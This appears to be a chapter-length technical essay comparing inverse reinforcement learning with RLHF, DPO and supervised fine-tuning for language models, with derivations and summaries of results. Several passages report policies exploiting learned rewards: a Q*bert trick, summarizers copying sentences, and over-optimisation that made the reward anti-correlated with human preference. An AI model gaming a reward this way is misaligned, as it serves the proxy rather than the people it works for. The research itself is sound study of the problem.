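T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The Q\*bert result is probably the weakest evidence, though it looks the most impressive, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly there and the policy had found a repeatable trick for making an enemy jump off the edge. The rankings in the table came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also had crowd workers rank the videos. Their rankings were only 63 to 88 percent accurate, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

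GAIL failed on every game, even though the researchers had tuned it on two of them. This was about as close as the period came to a direct test of adversarial imitation against learning from comparisons, and adversarial imitation did much worse. However, the test used raw video and mediocre demonstrations, which are hard for any imitation method to learn from. T-REX counts as IRL only in the broad sense, because it needs ranked demonstrations.

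With T-REX, a developer also no longer needs the good demonstrations that IRL requires, only varied ones that somebody has ranked. A language model can produce any number of varied answers, so people only have to supply the ranking.

### From continuations to summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought comparisons to pretrained language models, starting from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Contractors hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a prompt and chose the best of four continuations, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. The loss is the same as before, except that the denominator has four exponentials instead of two.

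This worked with very little data for simple matters of style. When the team asked for cheerful continuations of passages from books, 5,000 choices were enough to train a policy whose text people preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time. Quadrupling the data made no real difference.

For summaries, however, annotators preferred the new model, trained on 60,000 choices, to an SFT model 97 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 80 percent of the time on news articles. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries, 96 and 84 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had learned to copy. On news, it lifted whole sentences from the article 98 percent of the time. The contractors were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are very quick to verify. Taking the first three sentences of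 the text did even better with the same annotators.

The copied summaries were mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the new model and 8 from the SFT model. But on Reddit summaries, the researchers' choices matched the contractors' only 46 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. A large gain over SFT in the contractors' judgments therefore reflected standards that differed from what the researchers had in mind.

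The project also showed why alternating between reward and policy training is difficult in practice. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during each run on fresh judgments of the current policy. On Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting model's output to that of a model trained on judgments collected in advance, 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64 percent according to its results section. But a bug in labelling, reward fitting or policy training broke the entire run, and often the team could only debug it by separating the parts. Bad annotators also harmed training before anyone noticed. The researchers decided to work in batches from then on, collecting judgments, fitting a reward and then training the policy with the reward frozen. Adversarial imitation can't be separated this way, because its discriminator has to change along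 with the policy throughout the run. This seems to be a more important reason than the amount of compute required for why language-model developers avoided it.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted batched data collection and put much more effort into training and managing annotators. They paid by the hour, trained each annotator on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators and researchers then agreed on 77 percent of pairs in a test set, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

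The demonstrations were 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and the team held out about 5 percent of them for validation. There were 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an SFT model ten times as large. Annotators liked longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference between the feedback-trained and SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters.

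Frozen reward models had limits here too. As the team trained policies harder against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Over the project, the researchers trained four successive reward models, each on all the judgments gathered up to that point. That is far fewer than the thousands of updates in adversarial training.

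### When the demonstration is the worse answer

IRL does not fix one of the faults that Stiennon and colleagues identify in SFT, which is that the model learns to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones.

Their data allow a rough estimate of how much that matters. About 28,000 of the comparisons, over 40 percent, set a Reddit user's summary against a model's. IRL would use the same kind of pairs but count the human summary as the winner every time. The annotators preferred the model's summary in 43 percent of cases when it came from the large SFT model, and in 61 percent when it came from the small feedback-trained model. Once the model writes better summaries than the demonstrators, a reward inferred from the demonstrations pushes it in the wrong direction.

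This argument against IRL is strong for Reddit summaries, which people write quickly and for free, but much weaker for demonstrations by physicians paid to be careful, at least until the model outperforms the physicians.

### InstructGPT

By 2022 OpenAI had extended the recipe from summaries to nearly anything a customer might ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, to write the demonstrations and rank the model's answers. The SFT set had 12,725 prompts, which the *RLHF Book* rounds to 10,000, and the reward model's training set had 33,207.

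For each of those prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers settles every pair among them:

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the whole set contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. That seems like a lot of data for the effort involved.

The pairs are far from independent, though, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries about 18 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent judgments could carry. Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation because the model had to score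 each answer only once.

The gains over SFT in the three language projects look like this:

| Project | Demonstrations for the SFT model | Human judgments | Result compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | existing summaries, far more than 60,000 | 60,000 choices among four | preferred 97% (Reddit) and 80% (news), mostly by copying |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 123,169 by Reddit users, including validation | 64,832 pairs | beat human summaries 61% of the time; SFT model ten times the size, 43% |
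| Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725, mostly on prompts by the contractors | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | preferred 73% of the time |

All these figures compare a model trained on demonstrations with one also trained on tens of thousands of human judgments (except Ziegler and colleagues' copying model, which was trained without the demonstrations). They don't show what would have happened if the developer had spent the same money on more or better demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed a similar amount of annotator time for writing summaries, which they couldn't afford. None of the three projects included IRL among its baselines, which were SFT models, untuned or prompted models, and simple rules such as copying the opening sentences, so these experiments don't show that RLHF works better than IRL on language.

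The InstructGPT paper also reports how much computation the reinforcement learning stage used. For the largest model, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward took 60, which is about 12 times as much as SFT but less than 2 percent of pretraining. If adversarial imitation needs roughly one such reinforcement learning run, as GAIL did in its simulators, OpenAI could easily have supplied the computation for it in 2022, and for several failed attempts as well.

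### Why demonstrations stayed

RLHF built on imitation rather than replacing it. Ouyang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and most of the answers that contractors ranked also came from SFT models. An untuned GPT-3 often doesn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more story requests. Ranking several replies like that would do little to train a reward model.

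Demonstrations also had a minor use in setting the reward's zero point. Comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, so Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams both shifted the scores to make the human-written answers average zero.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on 12,725 of their own demonstrations and two other copies on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The FLAN and T0 models did slightly worse. Those collections consist largely of classification and short questions, while customers mostly wanted the model to write or brainstorm. Imitating a modest number of suitable answers already worked well, which left less room for a more sophisticated method to do better with the same answers.

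### What a judgment costs

By 2023, the ease of collecting comparisons was a standard argument for using them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. "Easier" can mean that judging requires less skill, takes less time or produces more consistent answers, and the evidence for each of these claims is different.

The argument that comparing outputs takes less skill than demonstrating them is good for backflips but less convincing for text, since anyone who can't write a safe answer about ibuprofen may not notice an unsafe one. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. A developer who wants comparisons of medical answers still has to hire physicians.

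The famous $36 for Atari doesn't carry over to language. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of annotator hours. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, each of the 64,832 comparisons took nearly two minutes, about 30 times as long as an Atari judgment. At the US minimum wage, those hours would cost $14,500, compared with under $500 at the Atari pace. Before comparing summaries, annotators had to write down what they took each one to mean and then read the post. The summaries were only 24 to 48 tokens long, and someone who had just read a post could probably write one in a minute or two. For this task, then, a comparison may have saved hardly any time over writing a summary.

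The same doubt applies to InstructGPT. Its demonstrations averaged only 38 tokens on contractor-written prompts and 88 on customer prompts, whereas a contractor who ranked nine answers had to read all nine. Direct timings of the two tasks are hard to find. The advantage of comparisons should grow with the length of the answer, because a page takes far longer to write well than to read. Modern answers are much longer than those of 2022. Stiennon and colleagues similarly expected reward modelling to scale better to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time.

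Christiano's and Ziegler's teams both found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, which is a reason to ask for comparisons instead. But comparisons are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and Stiennon's 72 percent. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent but tripled the cost, and the InstructGPT and Stiennon teams usually collected a single judgment per item. Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

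Each comparison takes a person little effort, but it carries less information than a demonstration because it records one choice between two complete answers rather than a choice at every token. In return, the comparison gives feedback on answers that the model itself wrote.

### When a model does the judging

The price argument changes again when models do most of the judging, as in DeepSeek's 2026 recipe, and also write many of the demonstrations. A model needs no special skill to write an answer beyond what it needs to judge one, and either task costs a fraction of what a physician charges.

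When both kinds of data are this cheap, price can't be a strong reason to choose one over the other. Price helps explain the decisions of 2017 to 2022, when people supplied nearly all of the data, and it may still matter in fields such as medicine, where developers want human experts. It doesn't explain why a developer who already owns a large set of demonstrations uses them only for SFT.

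## 2023 to 2025: RLHF and DPO described as inverse reinforcement learning

In the broad sense of IRL, developers have practised it since the first RLHF models, even if they use their demonstrations only for SFT. This broad usage has a mathematical basis, because the same equation links a policy to its reward whether the data are comparisons or demonstrations. The derivation of DPO shows how that equation works.

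### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

For each prompt $x$, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows how to replace this stage with a supervised loss.

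The derivation begins by finding the best policy on paper. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big),\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. However, its normaliser $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute for text.

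Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

RLHF searches for the policy that is best under a given reward. This equation lets a developer do the reverse and write down a reward under which a given policy is best. The only unknown term is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt.

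The comparison loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Substituting the equation into that loss therefore cancels the normaliser and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{better}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worse}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}}\mid x)}\Big)$$

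A developer can compute all four probabilities for answers already on file, so training needs no new samples and no reward network. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. (The same substitution in the likelihood of demonstrations just gives back the SFT loss.)

### The implicit reward in numbers

Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen. Answer A starts with a question about kidney disease, and answer B gives a dose immediately. The probabilities in the table are much larger than those of real whole answers, but only the ratios matter. The table uses $\beta=0.5$.

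| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.35 |

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is $\sigma(0.69)$, or 67 percent. The trained model writes the two answers equally often, but the implicit reward measures how training changed their probabilities, and training doubled A's and halved B's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes the reference policy in the optimum, as above. The summary in Sun and van der Schaar's survey omits it, which would make the prediction here 50 percent.

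If the next comparison in the dataset favours A, the update makes A more probable and B less probable, with a weight of 0.33. If it favours B, the update does the reverse with a weight of 0.67, because the model had wrongly ranked A above B. "Direct Preference Optimization" reports that the language model can degenerate without such weights.

Suppose annotators prefer A 80 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39. Probabilities of 0.32 for A and 0.08 for B achieve this, but so do 0.05 and 0.0125. In the second case both answers are less probable than under the reference model, and the probability they lost has moved to answers that no annotator compared.

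The implicit reward also fixes the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined, by setting the normaliser to exactly 1. Any reward function differs only by such constants from the implicit reward of some policy, so DPO loses nothing by dropping the separate reward model, at least if the policy network is flexible enough.

### The same optimum and different results

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy. The DPO paper compared them on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a classifier supplying the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward. Another task was to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61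 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, each at its best temperature.

Sun and van der Schaar, however, cite studies in which RLHF outperformed DPO once researchers had tuned PPO properly. Evidently, two methods with the same theoretical optimum can perform differently in practice, and either one can do better. A derivation that connects RLHF to IRL is therefore weak evidence that the two would produce similar language models, especially since RLHF and IRL also learn from different data.

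### One choice model for both kinds of data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the most explicit framework covering both RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL. It treats each comparison or demonstration as a noisy choice from a set of options. In maximum-entropy IRL, that set contains every possible trajectory. Maximum likelihood estimates the reward in both cases, and similar proofs bound the error.

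The proofs make the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the final internal features of a pretrained model that the developer keeps fixed. They also assume that people choose exactly as the formula predicts. For IRL, each action must also have only one possible result, as it does in text. The sum over the whole menu must be computable too, and for text it isn't.

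Under these assumptions, the error after $n$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, measured in the directions that the data cover. For maximum-entropy IRL, Zhu and colleagues give what they describe as the first bound of this kind. It is of the order

$$|\mathcal{T}|\,\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of possible trajectories. For 100-token answers that number exceeds $10^{510}$, so the bound would guarantee something only after more than $10^{1020}$ demonstrations. This doesn't show that IRL needs so much data, since it is only an upper bound, and Zhu and colleagues suggest how one might tighten it. But it does mean that the common framework currently offers no useful guarantee for IRL on language.

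The framework is more informative about how learned rewards fail. Suppose the data include many comparisons of answer A but very few of answer B. The reward estimate is 1.0 for A, give or take 0.1, and 1.5 for B, give or take 2. A policy that simply maximises the estimate chooses B, probably because of an estimation error. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which such a policy falls short of the best possible policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects.

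Their remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy by the low end of its plausible range. In this example the scores become 0.9 for A and −0.5 for B, so the policy writes A. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same remedy works for maximum-entropy IRL, although the guarantee again contains the enormous factor $|\mathcal{T}|$. They also see their analysis as justifying the penalty in InstructGPT that kept the policy close to the original model, where the data cover the answers better.

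### Rewards inside value functions

Robotics supplied another link. A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and many reinforcement learning methods train one anyway. If $V(s')$ is the total to expect from the next state onwards, then the reward for the action itself is

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

IRL researchers had already used this equation to learn from demonstrations without a separate reward network. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) used it to learn from comparisons by training the Q-function so that the rewards it implies agree with people's judgments.

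They prove that, for a fixed policy, the reward and the Q-function determine each other if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. They also prove that their method converges to the optimal policy for the best-fitting reward. The second proof applies only to problems small enough to list every state, and it requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that converges and a loss with a single minimum.

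Hejna and Sadigh had to penalise large rewards to give their objective a single minimum. Adding the same number to every reward does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it does change the Q-function, which could keep growing without the penalty. This familiar ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy in theory, but it can ruin training in practice. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, a simulated hopping robot's score fell from 74 to 10.

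With the penalty, the method matched or beat their own version with a separate reward network on six of eight simulated robot tasks. They ran no experiments on language, but they show that one version of their method becomes DPO if each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state.

A whole answer counts as that single action. In practice, RLHF's reinforcement learning stage works token by token, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO at that level. They assume that adding a token has a certain result, that both answers in a comparison begin from the same prompt, and that no reward follows the end of an answer. Annotators choose by the sum of the token rewards, with the usual noise. Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions then determine each other even without discounting. They also prove that DPO can represent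 any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the implicit reward of a token is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the expected future reward as the potential.

The shaping can move credit a long way. Suppose the reference model begins with the kidney question half of the time and otherwise gives a dose at once. After the question it always gives a safe dose. Only the safe dose has a true reward, which is 2, and $\beta$ is 1. (Each step in the table would really take many tokens.)

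| Step | Reference probability | Optimal probability | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney question | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Safe dose after the question | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| Dose without the question | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | −1.43 |

The careful answer beats the hasty one by 2 under both rewards, so annotators would make the same choices under either. But the implicit reward assigns the credit to the question, because that was the only point where the model had a choice. The implicit reward is useful for locating where an answer went right or wrong, but not for identifying which parts of the answer people value.

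Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at the two false statements and stayed nearly the same in the rest of the summary. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of a few examples.

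Their proof also implies that every language model, even one with random parameters, is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. Having an implicit reward therefore doesn't distinguish DPO from SFT or even pretraining. If it were enough to make a method IRL, all language-model training would count as IRL.

### Whether RLHF counts as IRL

Sun and van der Schaar, without relying on that argument, count RLHF and DPO as IRL because both infer an underlying objective from human feedback. They treat demonstrations, preferences and choices as evidence of goals that people find hard to write down, so which kind to collect is a practical question.

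Wulfmeier and colleagues, who apply IRL to language models, describe IRL and RLHF as related but distinct. They say IRL extracts information from demonstrations and the agent's own data, whereas RLHF uses labelled pairs. Some of the researchers who supplied the mathematics common to both methods make the same distinction. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody asks for comparisons in IRL, and Hejna and Sadigh write that the two methods' data differ significantly and require a very different approach.

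The two methods also explain different people's behaviour. An IRL reward explains why physicians write the answers they do, and the model trained on it then writes answers in their place. An RLHF reward explains why annotators choose one answer over another, but the model trained on it writes answers instead of choosing between them. Sun and van der Schaar define an IRL reward as one whose maximisation reproduces the behaviour in the data, which fits the first case better.

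Everyone in this dispute agrees on how the methods work, and the disagreement is over which usage of "inverse reinforcement learning" is more helpful. The broad usage has helped methods spread. Hejna and Sadigh were able to adapt a technique for learning from demonstrations so that it worked with comparisons, because they saw both as problems of inferring a reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that searching for the most probable answer under an ideal DPO model is equivalent to searching for the answer with the highest reward after the KL penalty. When they kept five candidate texts during the search, the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10 to 15 percent. With more candidates, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell. Optimising a learned reward too hard had already made summaries worse in RLHF. A reward inferred from demonstrations would probably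 have the same weakness, since it too is unreliable on answers far from its data.

The broad usage hides large differences in what a developer has to do. In the table, IRL means the adversarial kind.

| | RLHF | DPO | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | judgments between answers | judgments between answers | answers |
| Answers that get a lower reward | rejected answers on file | rejected answers on file | the model's latest answers |
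| New model text to fit the reward | none after the judgments | none after the judgments | needed throughout |
| New model text to train the policy | needed | none | needed |

Wulfmeier and colleagues timed SFT and GAIL, the adversarial method, on T5, an older Google language model. At the largest size they used, an SFT update took 1.03 seconds. A GAIL update took 1.41 seconds, plus 1.82 seconds to generate its samples, so each step took about three times as long, partly because GAIL used larger batches. They also tested an IRL method that can run without samples, which took 1.36 seconds per update. IRL therefore need not take three times as long as SFT, but the difference in data is unavoidable.

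DPO can even push the model in the opposite direction from IRL. Fitting a reward to demonstrations by maximum likelihood makes the demonstrations more probable. Rafailov and colleagues show that for answers drawn from the reference policy, the average implicit reward after DPO is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

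which is negative as soon as the policy has changed at all. Developers often create the reference model by SFT on the preferred answers. If it fits them well, DPO must then make the preferred answers themselves less probable on average, and Rafailov and colleagues observed this in training. The rejected answers lose even more probability, which is all the loss requires. If the preferred answers came from physicians, DPO would make the model less likely to write what the physicians wrote.

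The strict usage of "IRL" is therefore better for asking why developers don't infer rewards from demonstrations. OpenAI inferred a reward for InstructGPT from its contractors' rankings, which one can reasonably call IRL in the broad sense. But it didn't infer one from their demonstrations, and using the term broadly doesn't help explain why.

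## 2023 to 2025: whether a learned reward can improve on supervised fine-tuning

A developer who has physicians' answers can use them for SFT. IRL would use the same answers, so it is worth the extra work only if a reward inferred from them leads to a better model than SFT does. It does not lead to a better model if every answer can have its own reward, as the three-answer example showed and a short proof confirms.

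### When IRL and SFT produce the same model

For one prompt $x$, maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\log\sum_{y}e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

If nothing restricts the reward, one can always write it as $\log\pi(y\mid x)+c(x)$, where $\pi$ is some policy and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm of the sum is just $c(x)$. The constants cancel and leave

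$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is the SFT objective. The best reward is therefore the log-probability that the best SFT model gives to an answer, up to a constant, and the best policy for that reward is the SFT model itself.

In the three-answer example, IRL assigns A, B and C rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which are just the logarithms of their frequencies. An answer missing from the data would get minus infinity, so this reward is also useless for judging new answers.

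*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes SFT as matching the experts' distribution $p$ over whole answers. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model's distribution, while adversarial imitation minimises a different divergence between the two.

Generating text from the model during training doesn't necessarily help either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyse a simplified version of SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as the better answers and the model's own answers as the worse ones. Each update raises the log-probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of the samples. But on average the samples contribute nothing, since

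$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

and what remains is the SFT update. The developer would pay for the sampling and get some extra noise.

IRL can beat SFT only if one of the assumptions behind these results fails. The developer might restrict the reward, for instance by fitting a network that can't give every answer its own score. The model might write hidden reasoning before its answer, when the demonstrations contain no such reasoning to copy. Or the developer might replace the forward KL divergence with another measure.

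The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose about half of the physicians open with a question about kidney disease and about half with one about blood thinners, while one in a thousand garbles the two together. A limited model can't reproduce this distribution, so the choice is between two imperfect policies. The last column gives the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which averages over the model's answers instead of the physicians'.

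| | Kidneys first | Blood thinners first | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy with both openings | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Policy with mostly one opening | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

SFT minimises forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for rarely writing what experts often write, so it selects the policy that garbles a fifth of its answers. Minimising reverse KL selects the policy that patients would probably prefer, because reverse KL penalises a model for writing what experts rarely write.

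Computing the reverse KL, though, requires the experts' probability for each answer the model writes, which nobody knows. Sun estimates it with a discriminator, which is again adversarial imitation. He recommends SFT for closed-ended tasks and adversarial methods for open-ended ones, especially when there are few demonstrations. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters less as models improve, because a model that can match the experts exactly scores zero on both.

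### How errors build up over an answer

The classic argument for IRL is that copying gets worse as the task gets longer. In the standard analysis, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a cloned policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because it might make its first mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The paper also cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula. For 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 92 expected mistakes, compared with the upper bound of 250.

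Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the learner's extra cost compared with the expert falls to about $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

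DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on $u$. Suppose a model recommends a dose of ibuprofen before asking about kidney disease. A physician who took over the answer could still ask and withdraw the recommendation, so $u$ is small. But if a pharmacy system acts on the first dose it reads, no later text can correct the mistake. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and DAgger has no advantage.

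DAgger would also require physicians to correct thousands of the model's drafts at every token. IRL avoids this by scoring the drafts with a learned reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) offers some theoretical support for IRL, citing earlier proofs that its error depends less on sequence length than cloning's does, provided that the learner knows how its actions change the state or can try them out, a condition that language models meet.

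A change to SFT itself may be a simpler remedy. When Sun matches the distribution of partial texts instead of whole answers, the result is SFT with each token weighted by the share of the answer still to come. A token halfway through an answer counts half as much as the first one. This method needs no reward, and it gives the most weight to early tokens, where an error can affect the most later text.

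### Why copying may not get worse with length

The main result of Foster and colleagues is that cloning itself can avoid the quadratic growth. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ the largest total reward an answer can earn. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

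$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If each answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, an answer of 2,000 tokens needs no more demonstrations than one of 20, other things being equal. If every token can earn a reward of 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length. Previously, theory promised this rate only with an expert who corrects the learner.

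The proof treats whole answers instead of single tokens. The clone and the physician could disagree on a token somewhere in an answer the physician wrote, or somewhere in an answer the clone wrote. The two answers are identical up to the first disagreement, so the chance of any disagreement is the same in both cases. Training on the physician's text therefore limits how often the clone disagrees with the physician in its own text, and disagreeing lowers the reward by at most $R$.

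This works for the logarithmic loss used in SFT, but the conditions are demanding. Some policy available to the learner must match the expert. The same parameters must also be used at every position, as they are in a transformer, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the text.

Real physicians also don't always choose the same words. When the expert's choices vary, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many demonstrations only halve it. If every token earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that this limit applies even to learners who can ask the expert for corrections, so interaction doesn't remove it in general.

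They also partly address the objection that no network minimises the loss exactly. If the average loss per answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the shortfall rises by an amount proportional to $R\varepsilon$, with no extra factor for length. But the loss per answer is a sum over its tokens, so a fixed error per token still produces a larger $\varepsilon$ for longer answers.

One of their constructed examples is more favourable to methods that learn from their own attempts. The expert's behaviour in step one is extremely complicated, but any mistake there is easy to repair in step two. A learner that only copies needs more demonstrations as step one gets more complex, while one that can ask for corrections needs just a few episodes, because it can do step one badly and learn the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a physician's answer is similar in that its wording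 can vary widely while the rules for a safe dose are short. A reward that ignored wording might give IRL a similar advantage, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

In the experiments, cloning a simulated walker and an Atari player worked about as well for 500 steps as for 50. In a third task, a small transformer completed sequences of brackets, closing each open bracket in the right order, and the clone did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complicated network for longer sequences, and they show that its weights get larger as the sequences get longer. Their explanation is plausible, but cloning still got worse with length in the experiment closest to language.

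Compounding errors are therefore possible in text but not inevitable, and researchers had measured an effect of only about 1 percent in Wikipedia-style text. Experiments are needed to show whether IRL improves on SFT.

### Likelihood with a penalty on the reward

The broadest test of IRL against SFT in these years is by Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their main method adapts IQ-Learn, an IRL algorithm from control research that stores the reward inside a Q-function. A language model already produces a raw score for each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method treats these raw scores as $Q(s,a)$ and minimises

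$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

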